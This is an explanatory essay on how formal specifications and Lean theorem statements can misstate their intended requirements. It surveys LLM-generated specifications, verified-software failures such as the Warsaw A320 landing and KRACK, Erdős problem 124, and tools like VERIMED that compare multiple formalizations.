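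Verification passed incorrect programs 185 times. Wang and colleagues attribute 111 passes to specifications that copied the program's faulty behaviour and 74 to specifications that were too weak. Their automatic rule for this classification is questionable. It counts a specification as copied if the run-time checks stop enough of the program's runs, but after a successful proof, a check should normally stop a run only when the input breaks the precondition. The rule may therefore be detecting overly narrow preconditions. The hand labels still support the overall finding, with 48 copied specifications and 27 weak ones.

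The published counts can also be used to calculate the chance that a passing program is correct. If a program is equally likely to be correct or incorrect before verification, that chance is a / (a + b), where a is the share of correct programs that pass and b is the share of incorrect programs that pass. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts. "No pass" includes specifications that Frama-C couldn't parse.

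| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Incorrect programs that passed (of 903) | Chance of being correct after a pass | Chance of being correct after no pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 87% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 61% | 48% |

With GPT-5.5, a correct program was about seven times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, so a pass is useful evidence that the program meets the requirement, but far from proof. With GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio was only 1.6, and because the benchmark contains more incorrect programs than correct ones, over half of the programs that passed were incorrect. With all of the models, a failure was very weak evidence that a program was incorrect, because most correct programs failed too.

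Incorrect programs were no less likely to pass when they were simple. Among programs without branches or loops, GPT-5.4-mini's specifications passed for 29 of 48 correct programs and 29 of 72 incorrect ones. Among programs with nested loops, GPT-5.5's specifications passed for none of the 307 incorrect programs, but also for only 5 of the 172 correct ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, which has a model work through the code in ordinary language and then judge whether it meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. By the same arithmetic, its approval would raise the probability that a program is correct from 50% to about 93%. A formal proof is far more rigorous than a model's opinion, but here it was slightly weaker evidence that the program met the requirement, because the specification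 it was proved against could be wrong.

RULER, a method from Wang and colleagues, tries to make specifications more faithful by having the model interpret the requirement before it looks at the code. This step alone barely helped, raising the number of faithful specifications for incorrect programs from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. They then let the model revise its specification up to three times using Frama-C's output. Unlike SpecGen, which keeps revising until verification passes or its attempts run out, RULER uses a second model call as a judge, which can stop the revisions even if verification fails.

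Revision raised the number of faithful specifications to 799, and the number of correct programs that passed from 248 to 364. The exception was GPT-5.5 on incorrect programs, where the number of faithful specifications peaked after one round of revision and then fell to 251, below the 256 it had before any revision. Wang and colleagues suggest that further repair can pull a specification towards the faulty code. A drop of five could be chance, but the explanation is plausible, because a proof can fail when either the code or the specification is wrong, and the model may revise the wrong one.

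The study is a limited guide to ambiguity. Contest problems are short and carefully worded, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and many of the incorrect programs probably contain ordinary bugs rather than misreadings. A model might rely more on the code to interpret vaguer requirements, so copying could well be more common in industrial software.

### Proofs about code that relies on the specification

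In a larger system, other code relies on a program's specification, and proofs about that code can expose a wrong reading. In *Position paper*, Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017) call for "two-sided" specifications. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Science of Deep Specification* explains that these are connected to both implementations and clients. A *client* is code that uses a component, such as a program that calls a sorting function.

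The component's author has to prove that the component meets its specification. The client's author takes the same specification as an assumption and proves that the client works. Let N be the set of component behaviours under which the client does its job. The two proofs together establish

P ⊆ S ⊆ N.

If the specification accepts some behaviour that would break the client, S is not contained in N and the client's proof fails.

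Suppose a library function removes duplicates, and its program and specification both keep one copy of each number, so the function verifies. A shop passes it a list with one customer number per order to find the customers who ordered exactly once. The shop's programmer tries to prove that every customer in the result has a single order. The proof fails because the specification allows [0] as the result for [0, 0], where customer 0 has ordered twice. If a client only needed every number in the result to come from the original list, its proof would succeed under either reading, and the misreading would stay hidden.

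*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) applied this idea to AutoCLRS, a collection of textbook algorithms that AI agents had implemented and verified. For each algorithm, agents wrote a small client that runs it on a concrete input, then tried to prove from the specification that the client always gets the expected result. For insertion sort, the client sorts [3, 1, 2], and the proof must show that the result can only be [1, 2, 3].

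The agents found notable gaps in the specifications of 8 algorithms. The specification for a hash table, which stores items for fast lookup, had a gap in how it handled insertion. Inserting an item can fail if the table is full, but the specification didn't limit failure to that case, so a program that refused every item would have passed verification. The specification for Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, was also too weak. When the agents tried the algorithm on a triangle, they couldn't prove that the result had the lowest weight, or even that it connected the points, because the postcondition covered little more than array sizes and a few boundary values. After the agents strengthened the specification, they could prove that the algorithm picks the right two links.

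The agents judged the other 44 specifications precise enough, but Swamy and Lahiri warn that such small tests can miss gaps. The gaps they report are also weaknesses in the specifications rather than wrong readings of the requirement. A small client can catch a wrong reading only if its expected result was written by someone who read the requirement correctly. If an agent thinks that removing duplicates means keeping one copy, it will also write [1, 2, 3, 4] as the expected result in its test, and the proof will succeed. Swamy and Lahiri suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding them from the agents that write the specifications, to stop those agents from tailoring specifications to the tests. This could also reduce shared misreadings if the agents interpret the requirement differently. People should review the tests as well, which is easier than reviewing a long specification.

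In a larger example, Appel and three colleagues verified OpenSSL's code for HMAC, which uses a secret key to check that a message is authentic. Appel and Beringer proved that the C code follows their formal versions of two published standards. Petcher proved that other researchers' mathematical description of HMAC is secure, and Ye proved that this description is equivalent to the formalized standards. Appel reports that the four communicated little except through the specifications. If they had misread a standard in a way that changed HMAC's output, both the proof about the existing code and Ye's proof should have failed, unless the code and the mathematical description contained the same mistake.

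Connecting proofs in this way can make some misreadings harmless. The HMAC proofs and the proof that the CompCert compiler translates C correctly rely on the same formal definition of C. That definition may not exactly match the official C standard, which is written in English. Appel points out that a mismatch doesn't affect the final result, because the two proofs combine into one about the machine code that runs.

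A proof about a program can be combined with a proof about its compiler only if both use the same formal definition of the programming language. The seL4 team, which verified an operating-system kernel, tried the verified compiler CompCert on their code and found the result unsatisfactory. They had formalized C separately, and their interpretation of the standard might have differed from CompCert's, especially where the kernel deliberately breaks the standard's rules. Reconciling the two would have been difficult, so the team checked the machine code by another method.

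A client's proof can expose a wrong reading of a specification if the client depends on the point where the readings differ and its author worked out what the client needs without copying the specification's interpretation. The client also needs its own specification, which may be wrong too. Adding another client only moves the problem up a level, because the topmost specification has no verified client to test it. In the HMAC project, the topmost specification states that an attacker with limited computing power and no key cannot tell HMAC's output from that of a random function. Cryptographers have to judge whether that is what they mean by "secure".

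## Verified software and theorems that missed the intended meaning

There is no higher formal specification to check the topmost one against, so people have to notice when it is wrong. They have often noticed only after publication, after somebody found an attack or, in one case, after a fatal crash. Most of the best-documented errors came from omissions, mistranslations or false assumptions about the program's environment, and few came from ambiguous wording.

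### A text formatter with a proof

In *Programming by Action Clusters* (1969), Peter Naur developed a short program and an informal proof that it was correct. The program must take a text whose words are separated by blanks or newline characters and arrange it into lines. It may start a new line only where the text has a blank or a newline, it must fill each line as far as possible, and no line may hold more than MAXPOS characters.

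Critics found seven faults in the program over the next six years. Leavenworth noticed in his 1970 review of the article that the program usually puts a blank in front of the first word. In 1971 Ralph London reported three more faults, including that the program never stops unless it meets a word longer than MAXPOS. He corrected the program and proved his version formally. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, described three faults that London had missed. One was that the program drops the last word of the text unless a blank or a newline follows it.

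The blank before the first word is an ordinary bug that a single test run would have shown. The endless run and the lost word both concern the end of the text, which Naur's rules omit rather than describe ambiguously. The rules also omit what to do with several blanks in a row and with a word longer than MAXPOS, for which no output can satisfy them.

Goodenough and Gerhart also rewrote the requirement. In their longer version, a special character marks the end of the text, an oversized word triggers an error, and each run of blanks and newlines shrinks to a single character. Meyer (1985), in *On Formalism in Specifications*, admired the care in this version but criticized it. He listed seven "sins of the specifier" and, according to the blog post *On formalism in specifications* (2016), found six of them in the rewritten text. Meyer calls omission "silence" and separates it from ambiguity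 and from contradiction, where two parts of a text define the same feature incompatibly. Another sin is "overspecification", where the text describes a possible solution instead of the problem, such as an instruction to set the variable Alarm to TRUE when a word is too long.

One of the repairs caused a new problem. If the text begins with blanks, the rule about shrinking them requires the output to start with a blank or a newline, much like the fault Leavenworth had complained about.

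The rule about filling lines, however, is ambiguous. If MAXPOS is 10, the text "WHO WHAT WHEN" needs two lines. A program that fills each line before starting the next must print "WHO WHAT" and then "WHEN". Meyer's formal specification asks for the smallest possible number of lines, so it also accepts "WHO" followed by "WHAT WHEN". The mathematical notation makes clear which outputs the specification accepts, but the specification would still be too weak for a user who wanted each line filled before the next one started.

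### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320, Lufthansa flight 2904, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, killing two people. Besides its wheel brakes, a landing aircraft uses ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous if they deploy fully in the air. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's computers therefore allow these systems to work only after landing.

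A computer can't directly observe whether an aircraft has landed. The A320's computers let the spoilers deploy if both main landing legs carried enough weight or if the wheels were turning fast enough. They let the reversers deploy only if both legs carried weight. The crew expected a crosswind and touched down on the right leg first. The left leg followed about nine seconds later, more than halfway along the runway. Until then the weight condition was false, and the wheels slid on the water without turning fast enough to meet the speed condition.

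Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a rule in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) that explains this kind of failure. A requirement R describes the world outside the computer, such as aircraft and runways. A specification S may refer only to what the computer can sense and control. Assumptions about the environment, E, have to connect the two. The specification is good enough only if

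E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from E and S together. E and S must also be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Jackson himself used reverse thrust as an example. In simplified form, the Warsaw case looks like this:

- R: reverse thrust is available ↔ the aircraft is rolling on the runway.
- E: the sensor condition holds ↔ the aircraft is rolling on the runway.
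- S: reverse thrust is available ↔ the sensor condition holds.

R follows from E and S, so the reasoning is valid. But E was false for about nine seconds, and during that time R could fail even if the software followed S exactly. Even a correct proof that the software conformed to S would not have helped.

The Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions in bad weather and named the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor, so the false assumption only partly explains it. Loosening the sensor condition isn't an obvious fix, since that might allow reverse thrust in the air.

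### Verified systems and the unverified code around them

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three projects, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose software keeps data consistent across several computers. Testing and code review revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None of the bugs found were in the verified protocols themselves.

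Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do. A duplicated message could break the consistency guarantee. In Zave and Jackson's terms, E was false again, though this time the programmers could make it true by writing code that discards duplicates.

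Three bugs were in specifications. IronFleet was meant to make each client request take effect exactly once, even if the client sent it again after a delay, but its specification was too weak because it omitted this requirement. A program that carried out a bank transfer twice could therefore have met the specification. The last two bugs were in the verification tools, which could report success after the underlying solver had crashed.

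Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing the interfaces between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The study covers research prototypes, so it can't show how common such bugs are in commercial products.

Libcrux is a cryptographic library with formal proofs for many of its algorithms. In November 2025, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that its code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, could produce different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The fault was in low-level code for ARM processors without a special hashing instruction, and the proofs had assumed that this code was correct.

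In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan ran huge numbers of altered files through lean-zip, the compression library with a Lean proof that decompression restores the original data. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but he found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. He also found that lean-zip's unverified archive reader could crash on a file whose header specified an enormous size.

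None of these library bugs came from misreading a requirement. But a customer who hears that a library "is verified" may assume the proofs covered everything it does, when they covered only part of it.

### A secure handshake on an insecure network

The Wi-Fi security standard WPA2 uses a four-message exchange, the four-way handshake, to let a device and an access point agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan et al., 2005) proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. Users also want to keep outsiders from reading their traffic. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) described an attack, known as KRACK, that let an outsider read some of that traffic without violating either proven property.

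The device installs the key after it has received the third message and sent the fourth. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. An attacker within radio range can block the fourth message. The device then receives the third message again, reinstalls the same key and resets the counter that numbers its packets.

The reset is harmful because WPA2 encrypts packet number n by combining its contents p with a string of bits K(n) that depends on the key and on n. With ⊕ for the operation that flips each bit of p where K(n) has a 1, the encrypted packet is c = p ⊕ K(n). After the reset, two packets p₁ and p₂ can have the same number, and then

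c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ K(n) ⊕ p₂ ⊕ K(n) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

Because the key cancels out, an attacker who can guess the contents of one packet, such as a routine network message, can work out the other without learning the key.

The 2005 proof covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not how often a device installs it. This case is also an omission, because the proof left out the property that a device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. WPA2 required devices to accept a repeated third message, but Windows and iOS broke the standard by ignoring it. This protected them from the main attack, so they came closer to what users wanted than products that followed the standard.

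Vanhoef found the problem while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code for another article. He looked at the function call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) later modelled WPA2, including packet numbers and repeated messages, and proved that the patched protocol resists attacks of this kind.

### How Lean's conventions change a theorem

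A theorem makes no assumptions about a physical environment, but its formal statement can still differ from the intended one. Lean's conventions are a common cause. In Lean, a function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, usually assigns 0 to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined.

| Expression | Value in Lean | Usual meaning |
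|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0, for real numbers | 0 | Undefined |
| 3 − 5, for natural numbers | 0 | −2 |
| 1 / 2, for natural numbers | 0 | ½ |
| √(−4), for real numbers | 0 | Undefined |
| 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, as an infinite sum | 0 | Grows without limit |

These conventions don't let anyone prove a contradiction. They save users from proving that a divisor isn't zero every time they write a fraction. The theorems about division include that condition instead. For example, the rule that (a / b) × b = a applies only if b ≠ 0.

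A theorem stated in Lean can mean something different from what its author intended. "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 proves it, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. A programmer who wants two natural numbers to be equal might write a − b = 0, but this specification is too weak, because in Lean it holds whenever a is less than or equal to b. A specification can also be too strong. "(n − 1) + 1 = n" looks obvious, but in Lean it is false for the natural number n = 0.

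Division of natural numbers can make a whole theorem vacuous. Suppose a theorem is about numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, and has the condition

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 meet it, since ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. But if the writer doesn't specify that the fractions are rational numbers, Lean rounds each one down to 0. The sum is always 0, so no numbers meet the condition, and any conclusion about such numbers can be proved.

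All of these are mistranslations, which a reader has to know the conventions to spot.

### Erdős problem 124

The condition on 3, 4 and 7 comes from problem 124, one of hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) posted *Erdos 124 AI Solution* on the Lean community's chat forum, reporting that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved the problem in Lean "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

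The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of numbers d₁, …, dᵣ that meet the condition above, with each power of each number used at most once. Erdős published two versions. The one in two collections from 1997 allows the power d⁰ = 1. In the other, from a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, the powers start at a higher exponent, and the numbers must have no common factor.

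Allowing 1 makes the problem easy. Add the powers to a collection one at a time, smallest first, and suppose that sums of the powers collected so far give every whole number up to their total T. The next power u extends this range without leaving a gap if u ≤ T + 1. For each number d, the collection already contains 1, d, d², …, dᵐ⁻¹, which add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). The next power of d, dᵐ, is at least u, so each d contributes at least (u − 1)/(d − 1) to T. Adding these contributions and using the condition gives T ≥ u − 1, so no gap ever appears and the result holds for every positive whole number, not just for large ones.

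If the powers start at d instead, each d contributes only (dᵐ − d)/(d − 1), which can be too small for the argument to work. The condition about common factors also becomes essential. For example, the even numbers from 4 to 16 satisfy the inequality, but without the power 1, all their powers are even and cannot add up to an odd number.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, told the forum that Aristotle's proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. But that question was the easier version of the problem, and the proof appeared to leave the original version unsolved. Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the easier version before. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the hard version in 1997 and written it down wrongly. He also saw a reason to doubt this, because the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy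 argument, which may simply have been overlooked.

The Lean statement matched the 1997 text but not the problem that many mathematicians had in mind, so whether it was faithful depends on which of the two it was meant to capture. The mismatch probably arose because Erdős omitted something from his later wording, since neither version is ambiguous by itself. The announcement that an AI system had solved "Erdős problem 124" was ambiguous because the name could refer to either version.

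### Misstatements in Formal Conjectures

Aristotle's success drew attention to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean. Buzzard mentioned on the forum that DeepMind's statement of problem 124 also seemed to have an issue. Errors are hard to avoid in such a collection because trying to prove a statement often reveals a missing condition, and most of these statements have no proof.

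The maintainers warn users about this risk and rely on human reviewers, public corrections and AI provers to catch misstatements. An AI prover can expose a bad statement by proving or refuting it too easily. Joseph Myers pointed out in the forum discussion that the literal statement of a problem can be much easier than the intended one, and that mathematicians can then reword it to rule out the easy argument. He suggested running an AI system on the whole collection and reporting the misstatements it uncovers along with its successes and failures.

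When a problem asks for an answer, people also have to judge whether the answer is informative. If the question is which numbers have a certain property, a solver could answer "the numbers that have the property", and Lean would accept the proof. Formal Conjectures marks where the answer belongs in the statement, but does not check whether it is informative.

If a famous open problem turns out to have an easy proof, the formal statement may not match the intended problem, because many people have already tried to solve it. An easy proof is weaker evidence of a mismatch when the problem is obscure. Problem 124 had been open for almost 30 years, but perhaps only because nobody had spent even a few hours on it.

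### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checking statements becomes harder when hundreds of results appear at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November.

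Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of these Lean statements with the claims in the manuscripts, so it is unknown how many match. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more formalizations but did not describe how the company had checked the existing ones against the text.

Most of the errors that have come to light are faulty proofs rather than misstated theorems. For example, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

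OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists corrected claims and clearer hypotheses among the changes. If a revised manuscript has a formalization, someone needs to check again that the two match. Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification.

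According to OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had found the arguments, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The manuscripts and their Lean versions could therefore share a misreading. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze praises OpenAI for including a file that names the twelve main Lean statements, so readers can check those instead of 249 pages. The file lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no mathematician had yet signed off on the translation.

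In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, as a paper with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they don't match. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The extra derivative arises because the two proofs use different infinite sums. In another place, both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

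Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the differences they describe are in intermediate steps, not in the main theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma from the paper, because Lean has not checked that lemma.

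In a smaller experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and produced a valid proof that differed from the argument it was given.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from November 2026 was checked much better. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that doesn't depend on the 17-million-line proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that the proof's final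 theorem is exactly that statement.

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part ½, except the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where zeta has no value in ordinary mathematics but Mathlib has to assign one. Experts had examined this statement years earlier. Few of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts can have that advantage, since new research problems rarely have an existing formal statement.

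### What would have exposed the errors earlier

In most of these cases, people checked the part they had formalized and assumed that its connection to the outside world was correct. The errors were in that connection, and involved the end of a text, a wet runway, a repeated message, and a condition missing from a published problem. A small concrete example would have exposed many of them, though the right example is easier to think of afterwards.

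Ambiguity caused few of these errors, but it may not be rare in practice. A crash or an attack exposes a false assumption, whereas a program that follows a reasonable but unintended reading of its specification may run for years before anyone complains.

| Case | Main cause | What could have exposed it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Naur's text formatter | Omission, plus ordinary bugs | Running the program on a short text that ends without a blank |
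| Lufthansa 2904 | False assumption about the environment | Writing the assumption down and asking pilots when it might fail |
| Chapar | False assumption about the environment | Delivering the same message twice in a test |
| IronFleet | Omission | Checking whether a program that carries out requests twice still verifies |
| Libcrux | False assumption about unverified code | Comparing its output on different processors |
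| WPA2 | Omission | Trying to prove that traffic stays private, not just the key |
| Erdős problem 124 | Probably an omission in the published problem | Comparing the 1997 wording with the 1996 paper |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Mistranslation of intermediate steps | Comparing each lemma in the paper with its Lean version before publication |

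## Comparing several formalizations of one requirement

An SMT solver can find some of these examples before anything goes wrong. The writer formalizes the same requirement several times, and the solver searches for a case where two versions give different results. A language model can write a dozen versions in minutes.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents VERIMED, a tool built around this idea, and applies it to the safety requirements of a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood outside the body. Amazon sells a related service that checks chatbots' answers against company policies.

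### How the comparison works

The versions need a shared vocabulary, because a solver can't compare a formula about "temp" with one about "fluid_temperature". The writer starts with a fixed list of variables, each with a type and a description. VERIMED's list has 85 variables, including whether the alarm is on and how fast the blood flows. A set of background facts, C, rules out impossible states such as a negative flow.

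A language model then translates the requirement several times using these variables. Each translation starts from a fresh prompt, and VERIMED increases the randomness of the output so that less likely readings can appear.

Finally, the solver compares the versions in pairs. For two versions F₁ and F₂, it tests whether either of these formulas can be true:

- C ∧ F₁ ∧ ¬F₂ (a possible state that F₁ allows and F₂ forbids)
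- C ∧ F₂ ∧ ¬F₁ (a possible state that F₂ allows and F₁ forbids)

If neither formula can be true, the versions are equivalent, however different they look. For example, "if the volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm is on" is equivalent to "if the alarm is off, the volume is at most 400 mL". If either can be true, the solver returns a state that makes it true, and that state is a distinguishing example.

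If the background facts in C omit something obvious, the solver may return a useless example, such as a flow of −5 mL/min. Assumptions in C that are too strong can hide a real disagreement between the formalizations.

### A temperature range

Hall and Eiers illustrate the method with dialysate, the fluid that carries waste away from the blood. Its temperature T must be between 33 and 40 °C, and three translations treat the limits differently:

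- F₁: 33 < T < 40
- F₂: 33 ≤ T ≤ 40
- F₃: 33 < T ≤ 40

| Pair | Allowed only by the first version | Allowed only by the second version |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ and F₂ | Nothing | 33 and 40 |
| F₁ and F₃ | Nothing | 40 |
| F₂ and F₃ | 33 | Nothing |

The solver has to test both directions. In the table, F₁ allows nothing that F₂ forbids, so testing only for such states would miss the difference between the two. The solver also returns only one state at a time. If it returns 33 for F₁ and F₂, the writer can add the condition T ≠ 33 and run the test again to find 40.

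The writer can now ask the user whether 33 °C and 40 °C are each acceptable. If the user accepts 33 °C but not 40 °C, all three of the model's versions are wrong, and the right formula is 33 ≤ T < 40.

If C stated that the dialysate always stays between 34 and 39 °C, the solver would find all three versions equivalent, and nobody would ask about the limits.

### What VERIMED found

Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 requirements five times. VERIMED flagged 12 requirements because their translations weren't all equivalent. In one case, the requirements set the air detector's limit at 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and at 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed at exactly 200 mL/min.

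For each flagged requirement, the model received the conflicting formulas and rewrote the text with as few changes as possible. VERIMED then had the model translate the new text five times and repeated the process until the translations agreed, which they eventually did for all 12 requirements.

Some of the published counts are inconsistent. Five translations should give at most five distinct versions, but Hall and Eiers list 14 for one requirement and 6 for each of two others. They also report that only 44% of the compared pairs agreed before the rewriting, although the 52 unflagged requirements alone should have made that figure higher than 80%.

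One possible explanation is that some translations contained several formulas, which the tool compared separately. If a translation split "activate bypass and sound the alarm" into two formulas, the tool would then treat them as two different readings. Two of the rewrites fit this explanation, since they emphasize that several actions must happen together. If this explanation is right, some of the 12 flags resulted from how the model formatted its answer rather than from ambiguity in the text.

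VERIMED also runs four audits on the finished specification. Most requirements have the form p → q ("if p, then q"). M stands for all the requirements together with C, and M₋ᵢ for M without the requirement under test.

| Audit | Formula the solver tests | What it means if the formula can never be true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | The requirements contradict each other | No contradiction |
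| Vacuity | C ∧ p | The requirement never applies | None of the 39 conditional requirements was vacuous |
| Violability | C ∧ p ∧ ¬q | No possible state breaks the requirement | A possible state breaks each of the 64 |
| Redundancy | M₋ᵢ ∧ p ∧ ¬q | The other requirements already enforce this one | 2 of 64 were redundant |

For a requirement without a condition, the solver tests the negation of the whole requirement in place of p ∧ ¬q.

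The consistency audit is easy to pass because it requires only one acceptable state. Suppose a translation includes 200 mL/min in both of the air detector's flow ranges. At that flow the limit would have to be both 0.2 mL and 0.3 mL, so the specification rules out a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. The audit still finds no contradiction, because the specification allows every other flow.

One of the two redundant requirements is that the machine must stop the blood pump if the pressure in the vein falls below a limit, but another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The other redundant requirement is that the dialysate must bypass the filter if the dialysate's conductivity leaves the permitted range. A separate requirement states that the "conductivity parameter" must be between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. If the conductivity never leaves that range, the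 bypass rule never applies.

But deleting the bypass rule could remove a vital protection, because the "parameter" may be the value an operator sets, in which case the fluid's actual conductivity can still drift out of range. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason to review a requirement, not as proof of a defect. The temperature requirements have nearly the same wording, but the audit didn't flag them, so the specification must have treated temperature and conductivity differently.

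### Agreement on the wrong reading

When a model rewrites a text until its own translations agree, the model chooses the reading. Some of VERIMED's rewrites changed what the machine had to do. One requirement had a pump deliver anticoagulant, which stops blood from clotting, "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite said "at exactly the set rate" and dropped the volume. Another requirement said the blood pump "cannot be started" once a certain step is complete, and the rewrite added that it cannot be "kept running" either.

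For the air detector, the rewrite applies the 0.2 mL limit at 200 mL/min. This is the more cautious choice because the detector then tolerates less air, but nobody responsible for the machine made it. VERIMED's design includes a final review by the user, but a user who sees only the rewritten text may not realize that there was a choice. The tool should therefore also show the original wording and the distinguishing example.

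VERIMED detects ambiguity only when the model resolves it inconsistently, so the 52 requirements it didn't flag may be ambiguous too. If the model always follows the same default reading, the five translations will agree and the solver will find no differences.

A fixed vocabulary can also hide ambiguity. If the only variable for conductivity stands for the measured value, every translation will use it, even if the requirement is about the operator's setting. VERIMED's variables also describe a single moment, so its formulas can't fully express "the pump stops and remains stopped". Hall and Eiers acknowledge this limit and state that they did not directly measure whether the formulas match the intended meaning.

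They did test whether VERIMED notices deliberate faults, such as a changed threshold. It distinguished 249 of 256 altered requirements from the originals, and 63 of 64 in a second test with handwritten alterations. All 64 handwritten alterations left the requirements consistent, including one that reversed the order to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm when the dialysate is too cold. In both tests, VERIMED could compare the altered requirement with the formula for the original. Someone formalizing a new requirement has no correct formula to compare with, so these rates don't show how often VERIMED would catch a misreading.

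### Amazon's redundant translation

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Automated Reasoning checks that Amazon Web Services launched in August 2025. A language model first turns a company's policy into formal rules and a list of variables, which an expert can review. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, three language models independently translate the question and answer into logical statements, such as "if the customer is a full-time employee with 18 months of service, she can take parental leave".

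The service gives each statement a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that support it. If the score meets the threshold, which by default requires the support of all three, an SMT solver checks whether the statement follows from the policy. Otherwise, the service reports the translation as ambiguous and returns two competing versions with a case where they differ.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the score as the share of models with equivalent translations. Bayless and colleagues describe a looser test, in which a translation supports a statement if the statement follows from it, even if the reverse doesn't hold. A translation that gave everybody parental leave would therefore support the statement that full-time employees get it.

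Bayless and colleagues evaluated the service on questions about policy documents. They took answers that people had labelled as correct and made wrong ones by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions. An, Bayless and colleagues repeated the evaluation on a slightly larger set in a later version of the paper, under the same title. The table compares a single translation with three translations that all had to agree.

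| Evaluation | Translations | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
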